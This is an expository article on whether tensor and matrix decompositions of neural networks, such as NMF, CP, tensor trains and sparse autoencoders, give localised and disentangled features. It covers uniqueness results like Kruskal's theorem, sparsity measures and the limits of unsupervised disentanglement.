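# Do tensor decompositions of neural networks give localised, disentangled features?

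## What is decomposed, and what localised and disentangled mean

A trained neural network contains large arrays of numbers called weights, and it produces more arrays, called activations, for each input. A tensor decomposition rewrites one of these arrays as a sum or product of smaller arrays, called factors. Engineers mostly use such decompositions to make networks smaller. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use them because some factors look like meaningful parts, such as a pen stroke, the edge of a trouser leg or a group of related words. It is much less clear whether those factors are separate parts of what the network computes or only look that way when visualised.

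Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, decomposed a small classifier in two ways. They had trained it on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Its middle layer is bilinear, meaning it multiplies two linear projections of its input element by element, so they could write the layer's weights exactly as an array with three indices. They first decomposed the part of the array that drives a single output, such as the digit 5. Drawn as images, the leading factors show strokes. For the 5, the two largest positive factors pick out the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two pick out the bottom segment. They then computed the directions that matter most across all ten digits at once. The leading direction contrasts 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, with digits that have a prominent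 horizontal line, mainly the 5.

So the same weights yield a list of strokes or a list of broad contrasts between whole digits, depending on the decomposition. The division isn't perfectly clean, since one of the leading factors for the 6 matches the entire digit and the second shared direction concentrates on the top half of the image. Both lists reproduce the layer's outputs exactly if one keeps every term. Pearce and colleagues found the shared directions no easier to interpret than the digit-by-digit factors, though they expect the shared directions to become more useful as the number of output classes grows. Identifying the parts of this layer therefore requires choosing a decomposition and deciding what counts as a part.

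### The decompositions

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and the number of indices is called its order. A matrix has order two, and a colour image has order three because its indices are height, width and colour channel. Contracting two tensors means multiplying the entries that agree on a shared index, then summing over that index. Matrix multiplication is the most familiar case (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2023, *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks*).

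The singular value decomposition (SVD) applies to any matrix $X$ with $I$ rows and $J$ columns:

$$X=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sigma_r\,u_r v_r^{\top}$$

Each $u_r$ is a vector of length $I$ and each $v_r$ a vector of length $J$. The $u_r$ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the $v_r$. The weights $\sigma_r$ are non-negative and run from largest to smallest. Stopping the sum early gives the closest approximation (in squared error) with that many terms. The entries of the vectors can be positive or negative, so one term can cancel what another adds.

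Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids this cancelling. It approximates a non-negative matrix $V$ of size $N\times T$ by

$$V\approx WH,\qquad W\ge 0,\; H\ge 0$$

with $W$ of size $N\times M$ and $H$ of size $M\times T$. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, describes the $M$ columns of $W$ as building blocks of the data. If $V$ holds $T$ photographs of $N$ pixels each, every column of $W$ is itself a small picture, and the matching row of $H$ lists how strongly each photograph uses it. The usual procedure minimises the squared error between $V$ and $WH$. That problem is convex in $W$ alone and in $H$ alone, but not in both together, so different starting points can lead to different factors.

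For a tensor with three indices, the nearest relative of the SVD is the CP decomposition (short for canonical polyadic), a sum of outer products with one vector per index:

$$T_{ijk}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}A_{ir}B_{jr}C_{kr}$$

If $T$ has size $I\times J\times K$, the factor matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ have sizes $I\times R$, $J\times R$ and $K\times R$. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) point out in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* that $R$ may exceed all of the tensor's dimensions, which can't happen with the rank of a matrix, and that under mild conditions the terms are unique up to order and scale. However, finding a CP decomposition is NP-hard in general.

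The Tucker decomposition allows every column of one factor matrix to interact with every column of the others, through a core tensor $G$:

$$T_{ijk}=\sum_{p=1}^{R_1}\sum_{q=1}^{R_2}\sum_{s=1}^{R_3}G_{pqs}\,U_{ip}V_{jq}W_{ks}$$

The core has size $R_1\times R_2\times R_3$, and $U$, $V$ and $W$ have sizes $I\times R_1$, $J\times R_2$ and $K\times R_3$. A Tucker decomposition whose core is zero off the diagonal is a CP decomposition. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025), an informal post for interpretability researchers, describes CP as many simple interactions and Tucker as complex interactions in a smaller space. Each column of a CP factor is paired with exactly one column of each other factor, but a column of a Tucker factor can combine with many, so interpreting it also requires looking at the core. Requiring the factor matrices to be orthogonal gives the higher-order SVD. Pearce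 and colleagues obtained their shared directions with a simple version of this, in which they flattened the two input indices of the weight tensor into one and applied the ordinary SVD to the resulting matrix.

A tensor train writes the array as a chain of small tensors, each joined to its neighbours by an internal index:

$$T_{ijk}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{s=1}^{S}A_{ir}\,B_{rjs}\,C_{sk}$$

Here the factors have sizes $I\times R$, $R\times J\times S$ and $S\times K$, and a longer chain just has more middle tensors. To put a weight matrix into this form one first splits its row index and its column index into several smaller indices, and each link of the chain then carries one of each. For a chain of three, with the row index split into $p_1,p_2,p_3$ and the column index into $q_1,q_2,q_3$,

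$$W_{(p_1p_2p_3),(q_1q_2q_3)}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{s=1}^{S}A_{p_1q_1r}\,B_{rp_2q_2s}\,C_{sp_3q_3}$$

which physicists call a matrix product operator. Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, work through a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000. With each side split into $10\times10\times10$ and twenty values for each internal index, the three tensors hold 2,000, 40,000 and 2,000 numbers, 44,000 in place of a million. The activation along one value of an internal index is a bond feature, and it has no counterpart in an ordinary layer.

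The number of values an internal index needs (the bond dimension) is largely unrelated to the rank of the matrix. The identity matrix of size 1,000 has the highest possible rank, but it is the Kronecker product of three small identity matrices, so a chain with a bond dimension of one reproduces it exactly. A low bond dimension means that the chosen pieces of the index vary nearly independently. Whether those pieces correspond to anything a person would name depends on how someone split the index.

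### Weights or activations

All of these methods accept any array of the right shape. What the factors are about depends on the array.

Decomposing weights needs no data, and the factors describe what a layer does to any input, including inputs that never occur in practice. Decomposing activations requires a chosen set of inputs. For example, a researcher might run ten thousand images through the network, record a layer's outputs in a matrix with one column per image, and factorise that matrix. The matrix depends on which images the researcher chose.

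Decomposing a layer's activations can give a very different result from decomposing its weights. Suppose a layer with two inputs copies both numbers unchanged, and the two numbers are always equal in the chosen data. Every recorded activation then has the form $(t,t)$, so a single factor proportional to $(1,1)$ explains all of them perfectly, even though the weights contain two independent channels. The activation factor describes the layer accurately on those inputs, but it doesn't show what the layer would do with $(1,0)$.

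A central argument Pearce and colleagues make for working from weights is that factors of activations describe which features are present but not how the network built them. Their own method needs a set of output directions to explain. In a shallow digit classifier, the ten classes supply these. In deeper language models, the team had to take them from dictionaries they had fitted to activations, so the method still depended on the choice of inputs. Weights also don't show which inputs are common, so a large factor may concern patterns the network rarely receives.

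The dictionaries came from sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for decomposing the activations of language models. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ of length $d$, computes a longer vector $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b)$ of length $m$ (ReLU sets negative numbers to zero), and reconstructs $x$ as $W_d f+c$. Training makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero, either through a penalty or by retaining only the few largest; Pearce and colleagues retained thirty. Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_d$, of length $d$, is its direction in the activations. Apart from the constant $c$, this is again a matrix factorisation into directions and sparse coefficients, but there may be far more directions than dimensions. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, treat the SVD as the simplest autoencoder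 and argue that its limit on rank is often too tight, because neural activations typically fill all the available dimensions. They also warn that both methods assume what features look like, and can return latents that reflect those assumptions more than the network.

### Localised in what?

A factor is localised if most of its weight is on a few entries of a stated basis, and dense if its weight is spread over most of them. People call factors localised with respect to at least three different sets of entries.

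In image work, the entries are usually pixels or positions, so a localised factor looks like a stroke or an eye, and a dense one resembles a whole digit or a ghostly face. Elsewhere, the entries are neurons or the words of a vocabulary, and a localised factor involves five neurons out of thousands, or a dozen related words. In the remaining usage, a factor is local if it is inactive on nearly all the data and strongly active on a few examples, whatever it looks like when drawn.

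These can conflict, and Hoyer's experiments on a single database of faces are about the clearest example. When he forced each basis picture to put its weight on few pixels and left the coefficients free, the factors were local parts of faces. When he instead required each factor to be active in few photographs and left the pictures free, the factors spread across the whole face, because a factor that can appear in only a few photographs has to account for more of each one. His other example is a doctor who studies disease patterns. Most diseases are rare, but a disease can cause many symptoms, so the right factor for a disease is local over patients and dense over symptoms. A method that limited each factor to few symptoms would miss it.

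The difference between being localised in pixels and being localised in neurons is easier to overlook. The stroke factors of the digit classifier are directions in the layer's 512-dimensional input space, and Pearce and colleagues draw them by projecting them back through the preceding weights. Even when the drawing shows a tidy stroke, the direction may use few or many of the 512 coordinates.

For a number, a common choice is the Hoyer density of a vector $x$ with $n$ entries:

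$$D(x)=\frac{\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2-1}{\sqrt n-1}$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ the square root of the sum of squares. It is one minus the sparseness measure that Hoyer used to set his constraints. With four entries the denominator is 1, which makes the arithmetic short. For $(1,0,0,0)$ both norms are 1, and the density is 0. For $(3,4,0,0)$ the norms are 7 and 5, their ratio is 1.4, and the density is 0.4. For $(1,1,1,1)$ the norms are 4 and 2, and the density is 1.

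Four equal nonzero entries out of sixteen have a density of $(2-1)/(4-1) = 1/3$, although they make up a quarter of the entries. Density also depends on the total number of entries, so the same four in a digit image of 784 pixels give about 0.04. The squared ratio $(\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2)^2$ equals 4 in both cases, and Pearce and colleagues use it as an effective count of pixels. Dooms and Gauderis give the expected density of a vector with random Gaussian entries as 0.8, not 1, so a factor with a density of 0.75 is hardly more concentrated than noise.

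Rescaling a vector leaves its density unchanged, which is the main attraction of the measure. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) also relies on this property when it averages Hoyer's sparseness over the columns of a factor matrix, with the caveat that the measure arguably captures skewness more than sparsity. Density ignores the order of the entries, so four adjacent pixels score the same as the four corners of the image. To tell whether a feature is "localised" in the everyday sense of one small region, we have to look at the picture or measure distance separately. Density also depends on the basis. If we rotate the axes so that one of them points along $(1,1,1,1)$, that vector becomes $(2,0,0,0)$, whose density is 0. Pixels come with a given basis, but the internal index of a tensor train has no preferred one, so a density measured there can be an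 accident of how the software stored the factors.

The formula can apply to any of the three lists. Dooms and Gauderis apply it to inputs by computing it for each latent over all the samples in a batch. They add the result to the training loss, which pushes every latent to respond sharply to a few samples.

### Disentangled from what?

The oldest current meaning of "disentangled" comes from representation learning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a position paper by Bengio and co-authors, who wanted representations that "disentangle the factors of variation" in data. These factors are causes such as an object's rotation, the lighting or a person's gender, and a representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates follows one of them. Checking this requires knowing the causes, which is why so much of the work uses images that researchers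 generated themselves.

Interpretability researchers more often use "disentangled" to mean one concept per factor. A neuron that responds to a single concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions. Earlier researchers had suggested the idea, and Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data. One of these networks had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was rarely active, it kept more of them despite some interference, because rare features are seldom active together.

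If real networks do this, some decompositions will have too few factors. A matrix with $d$ rows has at most $d$ orthogonal factors, so if $d$ dimensions represent $3d$ concepts, no orthogonal decomposition can give each concept its own factor, however well it reconstructs the matrix. CP decompositions and sparse autoencoders can have more factors than dimensions, so they avoid at least this problem. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own orthogonal factors and do not claim that each one is guaranteed to have a single meaning.

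In the third sense, which concerns the computation, factors are disentangled if changing or deleting one alters only one function of the network. The digit classifier partly meets this standard. For a given digit, the contributions of its factors add up with no cross terms, so removing one does not change what the rest contribute to that digit. But factors of different digits overlap, so an input that runs along one factor of the 3 may also excite factors of other digits. To act on one factor alone, the team had to compute a different input pattern, which largely cancels the overlaps. For the 3, this pattern does not look like the digit, although the factor itself does.

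These meanings do not coincide, and localised factors are not automatically disentangled, as an example that Elhage and colleagues borrow from the literature on neural codes shows. The example has sixteen items, made of four shapes in four colours. One code has a neuron for each item: a red-triangle neuron, a red-square neuron and so on. Each neuron responds to one item out of sixteen, so its density over the items is 0, and "red triangle" is arguably one concept. But each neuron ties a shape to a colour, so the two causes of variation are entangled. Another code has four neurons for shape and four for colour. It separates the causes, but its triangle neuron fires on four of the sixteen items, with a density of a third. Choosing between these codes by density alone would therefore favour the one that entangles shape and colour. A binary code needs only four neurons, each firing on eight of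 the items, and if the codewords are assigned arbitrarily, those eight have nothing in common.

### The tests

Researchers have a few ways to check whether a factor means something, and these relate to different meanings of "disentangled".

Class purity is the easiest number to produce when the data have labels. Hamreras and colleagues define it for a feature $b$ as

$$\mathrm{Purity}(b)=\frac1k\max_c N_{b,c}$$

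where $N_{b,c}$ counts how many of the $k$ inputs with the most extreme activations belong to class $c$. They set $k$ to 100 and computed purity separately for the largest and the smallest activations, then kept the better of the two. The level that chance alone produces depends on these choices. With $k=1$ every feature scores a perfect 1. With ten equally common classes and $k=100$, a feature with no preference at all still scores somewhat above 0.1, because the maximum picks out whichever class happened to come up most, and taking the better of two tails raises it again.

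Interventions also need a baseline, because adding any strong pattern to an image will hurt a classifier. Pearce and colleagues therefore compared the patterns they built from factors with random rearrangements of the same pixels, and the real patterns reduced accuracy considerably more. A matched control extends this idea to any score by measuring it in the same way on a comparable network, or a comparable set of directions, without the decomposition. Hamreras and colleagues state that the features in their tensor-train layer are not inherently more class-selective than those of an ordinary layer, although the high purities they report would have suggested otherwise on their own.

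| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection: draw the factor or list its strongest inputs | A person recognises a stroke, an edge or a theme | That the network uses the factor that way, or that the factors nobody printed look as good |
| Class purity: find the share of the commonest class among the strongest inputs | The extreme activations of a factor pick out one class | What the factor does at moderate activations, or whether it follows a cause that has no label, such as slant |
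| Stability: train again from another random start and compare | The pattern comes from the data and the architecture, not from one lucky run | That the pattern is a single concept, since a mixture can recur every time |
| Truncation: keep only the largest factors and measure accuracy | A few factors carry most of the behaviour | That any one of them has a meaning by itself |
| Known ground truth: use a task whose correct parts someone fixed beforehand | The method recovers those parts, or fails to | That it does the same in networks whose parts nobody knows |
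| Intervention: remove, add or amplify one factor | The factor has a causal effect on the output | That other functions stayed intact, unless someone measures those as well |
| Matched control: repeat the measurement without the decomposition | How much of a score the decomposition accounts for | Whether the score measures meaning at all |

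## Why the constraints on a decomposition decide whether its factors are local

Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, applied three methods to the same 2,429 photographs of faces. Each photograph had 19 by 19 pixels, so the data formed a 361 by 2,429 matrix $V$. Each method approximated $V$ as $WH$, with 49 basis pictures in the columns of $W$. NMF gave parts of faces, such as mouths and noses in different positions and shapes. Principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of the SVD that finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, gave patterns covering the whole face. Vector quantisation, which matches each photograph to a single prototype, also gave whole faces.

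The methods place different constraints on $W$ and $H$. Vector quantisation allows one nonzero coefficient per photograph, so a single basis picture must represent the whole face. PCA requires orthogonal basis pictures. Two non-negative pictures are orthogonal only if no pixel is nonzero in both, so overlapping pictures need some negative entries, and PCA builds a face by adding some face-like pictures and subtracting others. NMF can only add pictures, so a basis picture with a wide mouth is of little use for a face with a narrow one, because no other picture can remove the excess. This favours small pieces that many faces share but doesn't guarantee them.

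The same effect appears in text. Lee and Seung factorised the word counts of encyclopedia articles into 200 features and found groups of related words. The word "lead" was prominent in one group with "metal" and "copper" and in another with "rules" and "law". They did not claim that non-negativity is enough to learn parts, and they expected the method to have difficulty with objects seen from very different viewpoints.

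### Why a good fit does not settle the factors

Suppose $X=AB$. For any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size,

$$X=AB=(AR)(R^{-1}B)$$

so $AR$ and $R^{-1}B$ reproduce $X$ exactly as well as $A$ and $B$ do. The columns of $AR$ are mixtures of the columns of $A$, and they can look completely different. Reconstruction error therefore gives no reason to prefer one set over the other.

The 2 by 2 identity matrix is the smallest interesting case:

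$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The factors along the axes have a Hoyer density of 0, the lowest possible, and the diagonal factors have a density of 1, the highest. Even the SVD allows both sets of factors, because the two singular values are equal and both sets are orthogonal.

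Non-negativity excludes the second version, which contains a negative entry. Each zero in the identity matrix is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so every one of those products must be zero. Because of these zeros, the only non-negative factors that reproduce all four entries are the two axes, up to order and scale.

If the data contain no zeros, this argument fails. Take

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&t\\t&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\frac{1}{1-t^2}\begin{pmatrix}2-t&1-2t\\1-2t&2-t\end{pmatrix}$$

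For every $t$ between 0 and 1/2, $WH=V$ and all the entries are non-negative, so NMF permits all of these factorisations. The columns of $W$ range from the axes at $t=0$, with density 0, to $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$ at $t=1/2$, with a density of about 0.82. The singular values, 3 and 1, are different, so the SVD has only one answer here, with the dense directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

As $t$ rises, the columns of $W$ become denser and the rows of $H$ become sparser, until at $t=1/2$ each row of $H$ has one nonzero entry. Requiring sparse basis pictures gives $t=0$, and requiring sparse coefficients gives $t=1/2$. Hoyer's face experiments, described earlier, showed the same effect on a larger scale, with the first constraint giving parts and the second giving whole faces.

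### When NMF recovers the parts

Donoho and Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* treats the question geometrically. Each image is a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, so non-negative data lie in the positive orthant, the region where no coordinate is negative. The non-negative combinations of the basis pictures form a cone with flat sides. In an exact NMF, this cone contains all the data and stays inside the orthant, and the NMF is unique if only one such cone fits. In the example above, there is room to narrow the cone because the data points $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ lie well inside the quadrant, whereas the columns of the identity matrix lie on its edges and leave no room.

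Their theorem gives conditions under which only one cone fits. Every image must be the sum of a fixed number of parts, each of which can take several positions. For each part in each position, there must be a pixel that is nonzero only when that part is in that position. The dataset must also contain every combination of positions. NMF with one factor per part and position then recovers the true pictures, up to order and scale.

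Donoho and Stodden tested this on a synthetic dataset called Swimmer. Each 32 by 32 pixel image shows a stick figure with a fixed torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb can be in one of four positions, and the dataset's $4^4=256$ images cover every combination. NMF separated the sixteen limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of the limb factors.

The torso violates the conditions because it never moves. The ghosts arise because NMF can add a quarter of the torso to each of the sixteen limb pictures. Every image contains exactly four limbs, so the four quarters add up to one full torso, and the sixteen pictures reproduce the whole dataset with no error. This takes one factor fewer than using sixteen limbs and a separate torso. Parts that always occur with something else are therefore hard for NMF to separate, even on clean data.

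Donoho and Stodden also argue that strictly positive data always have many factorisations. Their construction uses one factor per pixel, as in the 2 by 2 example, and the conclusion can fail with fewer factors. One counterexample has six pixels, six images and three factors, where the rows of $W$ and the columns of $H$ are each the six orderings of $(4,1,0)$. Any two of these vectors share a position where both are positive, so $WH$ has no zeros, but the zeros in $W$ and $H$ are enough to make the factorisation unique up to order and scale.

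Real faces don't satisfy the conditions of the theorem. No database pairs every nose with every mouth, and in badly aligned photographs the same pixel may show an eye in one and a cheek in another. Hoyer's results are consistent with this. He reproduced the parts that Lee and Seung had found, but standard NMF gave whole-face factors on a second face database, ORL. He repeats an earlier explanation, that the ORL images are less well aligned. As he required sparser basis images, the ORL factors changed from whole faces to parts.

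Requiring sparse coefficients and leaving the basis pictures free, which produced whole faces in the other experiment, can produce more recognisable features on other data. Hoyer also factorised small patches of natural images, after filtering them for contrast and storing the positive and negative contrasts separately. Standard NMF returned round blobs. With sparse coefficients and unconstrained pictures, he got oriented edges and lines, which vision researchers widely regard as the better description. An edge accounts for more of a patch than a blob does, so edges are better suited to a code that can use only a few factors per patch.

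### Keeping the two dimensions of an image

NMF turns each image into a column of numbers and discards the information about which pixels share a row. In *Non-Negative Tensor Factorization with Applications to Statistics and Computer Vision*, Shashua and Hazan (2005) instead stacked the images into a tensor with indices for row, column and image, and fitted a CP decomposition with non-negative entries. Each factor picture is an outer product $uv^{\top}$ of one vector over rows and one over columns. For faces of 19 by 19 pixels, a factor picture takes 38 numbers to store, compared with 361 for an NMF picture.

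On Swimmer, this method recovered all seventeen parts, including the torso. A limb and a faint torso together generally don't form a single outer product, so one factor can't easily represent both. But a diagonal limb isn't an outer product either, so the method needed 50 factors for the seventeen parts. Shashua and Hazan added up the pieces of each limb before displaying them.

They did something similar with faces. The individual factors were sharper and sparser than those of NMF, but the recognisable eyes and cheeks appeared after they had summed the factors concentrated in the same region of the image. They describe the NMF factors as full of ghosts, although Lee and Seung had reported finding parts in the same database. Neither paper gives a count or a blind comparison, so the judgement of how local the NMF factors were depends partly on who looked at them.

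Shashua and Hazan expected better parts because a CP decomposition is nearly always unique, while an NMF often isn't. Hazan, Polak and Shashua make the same argument in the companion paper, *Sparse Image Coding using a 3D Non-negative Tensor Factorization*. Both papers rely on a theorem Joseph Kruskal published in 1977.

### Kruskal's condition

Take a CP decomposition with $R$ terms and factor matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, each with $R$ columns. The Kruskal rank of a matrix, or k-rank, is the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. The columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ have k-rank 2, because any two of them are independent and all three are not. The columns $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have an ordinary rank of 2 but a k-rank of only 1, because the first two are proportional. Kruskal proved that if

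$$k_A+k_B+k_C\ge 2R+2$$

then no other decomposition with $R$ terms exists, apart from reordering the terms and rescaling the vectors within each term.

With $R=2$, the three k-ranks must add up to at least 6, so each must be 2. One example is a tensor with two 2 by 2 slices, the identity matrix $T_1$ and the diagonal matrix $T_2$ with diagonal entries 1 and 2. One decomposition of it uses the standard basis vectors as the columns of both $A$ and $B$. The columns of $C$ are $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, which list each term's weight in the two slices. All three k-ranks are 2, so the condition holds.

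We can check directly that the diagonal directions no longer work. In any decomposition with two terms, each slice has the form $T_k=A D_k B^{\top}$, where $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix holding the weights for that slice. Then

$$T_2T_1^{-1}=A\,D_2D_1^{-1}A^{-1}$$

and the columns of $A$ must be eigenvectors of $T_2T_1^{-1}$, meaning vectors that this matrix only rescales. Here the matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, and its only eigenvectors are the axes. The second slice has removed the ambiguity without any constraint on signs. If it had been three times the identity, both columns of $C$ would have been $(1,3)$, the k-ranks would have summed to 5, and every vector would have been an eigenvector. The diagonal directions would then fit as well as before.

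A matrix is a tensor with one slice, so its factor matrix $C$ has a single row. Any two columns of $C$ are therefore proportional, and $k_C$ is at most 1. Since $k_A$ and $k_B$ can't exceed $R$, the three k-ranks add up to at most $2R+1$, one short of the $2R+2$ that Kruskal's condition requires. *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*, by Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, states the condition for a tensor with $m$ indices, where the right-hand side is $2R+m-1$. For $m=2$ this is $2R+1$, but two k-ranks add up to at most $2R$. The mixing matrix in the earlier formula shows that matrices of rank two or more lack unique factors, so the failure isn't a weakness of Kruskal's proof.

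The condition also permits more terms than dimensions. Five vectors in general position in four dimensions have a k-rank of 4, so three such sets meet the condition, since $4+4+4=12=2\cdot5+2$. A decomposition can therefore be unique even when superposition gives the tensor more terms than dimensions.

As Rhodes (2009) emphasises in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a decomposition that violates it may still be unique. The theorem also concerns exact decompositions, whereas keeping a few terms of a noisy tensor gives only an approximation. The original proof gives no procedure for finding the factors. Until recently, an efficient general method existed only for cases like the example above, where two factor matrices have full k-rank. Bhargava and colleagues give an algorithm for every tensor that meets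 the condition, but its running time grows exponentially with the smallest of the three k-ranks.

The theorem does not cover the Swimmer result. The pieces of a diagonal limb appear and disappear together, so their columns in $C$ are proportional and $k_C=1$. The images have 32 rows and 32 columns, so $k_A$ and $k_B$ are at most 32. The sum $k_A+k_B+k_C$ is therefore at most 65, but the theorem requires at least 102 for 50 terms. Non-negativity can still determine the pieces, because a diagonal stroke with one pixel in each row and column is an identity matrix, whose non-negative factors are unique.

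The same problem affects another demonstration by Hazan and colleagues. They copied a single photograph of a face twenty times, decomposed the stack, and presented the resulting local parts as an advantage of tensors over NMF. But twenty identical slices carry no more information than one, so the third index can't resolve any ambiguity. The decomposition reduces to a non-negative factorisation of the photograph itself, treated as a matrix of rows and columns.

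### Internal indices have no preferred basis

Uniqueness is a property of CP and not of tensor decompositions in general. Borsoi and colleagues note that neither Tucker decompositions nor tensor trains have it. In a tensor train, we can insert an invertible matrix $X$ and its inverse at any internal index:

$$\sum_{r}A_{ir}B_{rjs}=\sum_{r}(AX)_{ir}\,(X^{-1}B)_{rjs}$$

where $X^{-1}$ acts on the first index of $B$. Absorbing $X$ into one tensor and $X^{-1}$ into the next changes both, but, as Hamreras and colleagues point out, the weight matrix stays exactly the same. This is basis freedom. Physicists call it gauge freedom. In a Tucker decomposition, the core tensor can absorb the inverse in the same way.

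The density of a set of bond features can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of how the factors are stored. Rotating a two-valued index by 45 degrees turns the activations $(3,0)$ into roughly $(2.1,2.1)$ and leaves every output of the network unchanged. The matrix $X$ need not be a rotation, so the angles between directions can change too. The choice of $X$ can also raise or lower a class purity computed separately for each bond feature.

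An ordinary layer followed by a ReLU doesn't have this freedom between its neurons, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and mixing the neurons before it usually gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. Only reordering and positive rescaling give the same result either way, and these are also the only changes that a unique NMF allows. A tensor train has no such nonlinearity at its internal indices.

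A convention can remove most of the freedom. Building the tensor train from a trained weight matrix with repeated SVDs gives each internal index orthogonal directions ordered by singular value, and only their signs remain free if the singular values differ. This makes the bond features reproducible, but it is doubtful that it makes them interpretable, because the SVD requires orthogonal directions, and for the matrix with entries 2 and 1 those were the dense ones. A tensor train that is trained directly doesn't automatically follow this convention.

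### Unique factors need not be meaningful

Borsoi and colleagues write that strong uniqueness guarantees allow a direct interpretation of the factors. This is true only with a further assumption. Suppose three factor matrices with $R$ columns each are filled with random numbers, where $R$ is at least two and no larger than any of the tensor's dimensions. With probability one, all three k-ranks equal $R$. Kruskal's condition then holds because $3R\ge2R+2$, so the resulting tensor's factors are unique even though they are noise. In a less extreme case, non-negativity may completely determine the pieces of a diagonal Swimmer limb, but people wouldn't consider those pieces parts of a body.

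If a tensor has a unique exact decomposition, any two researchers who find an exact decomposition of it will find the same one. Its factors are the causes of the data only if the data also arose in the way the decomposition assumes.

Kruskal's own motivation came from statistical models in which that assumption is explicit. Imagine that people of two hidden types answer three yes-or-no questions, and that within each type the answers are independent. The probabilities of the eight possible answer patterns form a 2 by 2 by 2 tensor:

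$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\sum_{c=1}^{2}P(c)\,P(x_1|c)\,P(x_2|c)\,P(x_3|c)$$

This is a CP decomposition with one term per type. If the types differ in how often they say yes to each question, all the k-ranks are 2, and the table of answers determines each type's size and its yes rate for each question. Two questions would not be enough, because they give only a matrix. The interpretation assumes that answers are independent within each type. If two of the questions are paraphrases of each other, the calculation may still return two unique components, but these need not correspond to the types.

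### Whether unsupervised disentanglement is possible

The same issue arises for methods far more flexible than NMF or CP, such as neural networks that learn to compress and regenerate images. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved a theorem about disentanglement, meaning one coordinate per cause of variation. Let $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$ be $d \ge 2$ independent causes, each with a probability density. Then infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ give $f(z)$ exactly the same distribution as $z$, even though every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$ almost everywhere.

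For two causes that follow the standard normal distribution, a rotation by 45 degrees is enough. The values

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

are again independent standard normal variables, and each mixes both causes. For other distributions, the proof first stretches each cause separately until it is normal, rotates the result, and then undoes the stretching.

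Suppose a function $g$ turns the causes $z$ into images $x=g(z)$. The function $g(f^{-1}(z'))$ then turns the mixed causes $z'=f(z)$ into the same images with the same frequencies. Someone who has only the images can't tell whether the true causes are, say, rotation and lighting or two blends of rotation and lighting. A representation that is disentangled under one account is entangled under the other. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

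The theorem assumes that $g$ may be almost any function and that we know only that the causes are independent. A method can still succeed on a particular dataset if its built-in preferences happen to match the causes. The theorem is also consistent with the uniqueness results above, because those restrict $g$ severely. If $g$ is linear and at most one of the independent causes is normal, even ordinary data determine the causes up to order and scale. This is the basis of independent component analysis (ICA). The normal distribution is the exception because it looks the same after a rotation.

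Most researchers who have responded from the field of identifiability, which studies when data determine a model's parameters, accept the theorem and add information. Khemakhem and co-authors showed in 2020 that the causes can be recovered, up to order and a separate transformation of each, if they are independent given an observed variable, such as time or a class label, and their distributions change sufficiently with it. This variable plays much the same role as the second slice in the Kruskal example. Locatello and other colleagues showed in the same year that pairs of images can suffice if each pair differs in only some of the causes. Horan, Richardson and Weiss kept the problem fully unsupervised in 2021, but assumed that the causes are not normally distributed and that $g$ preserves small distances.

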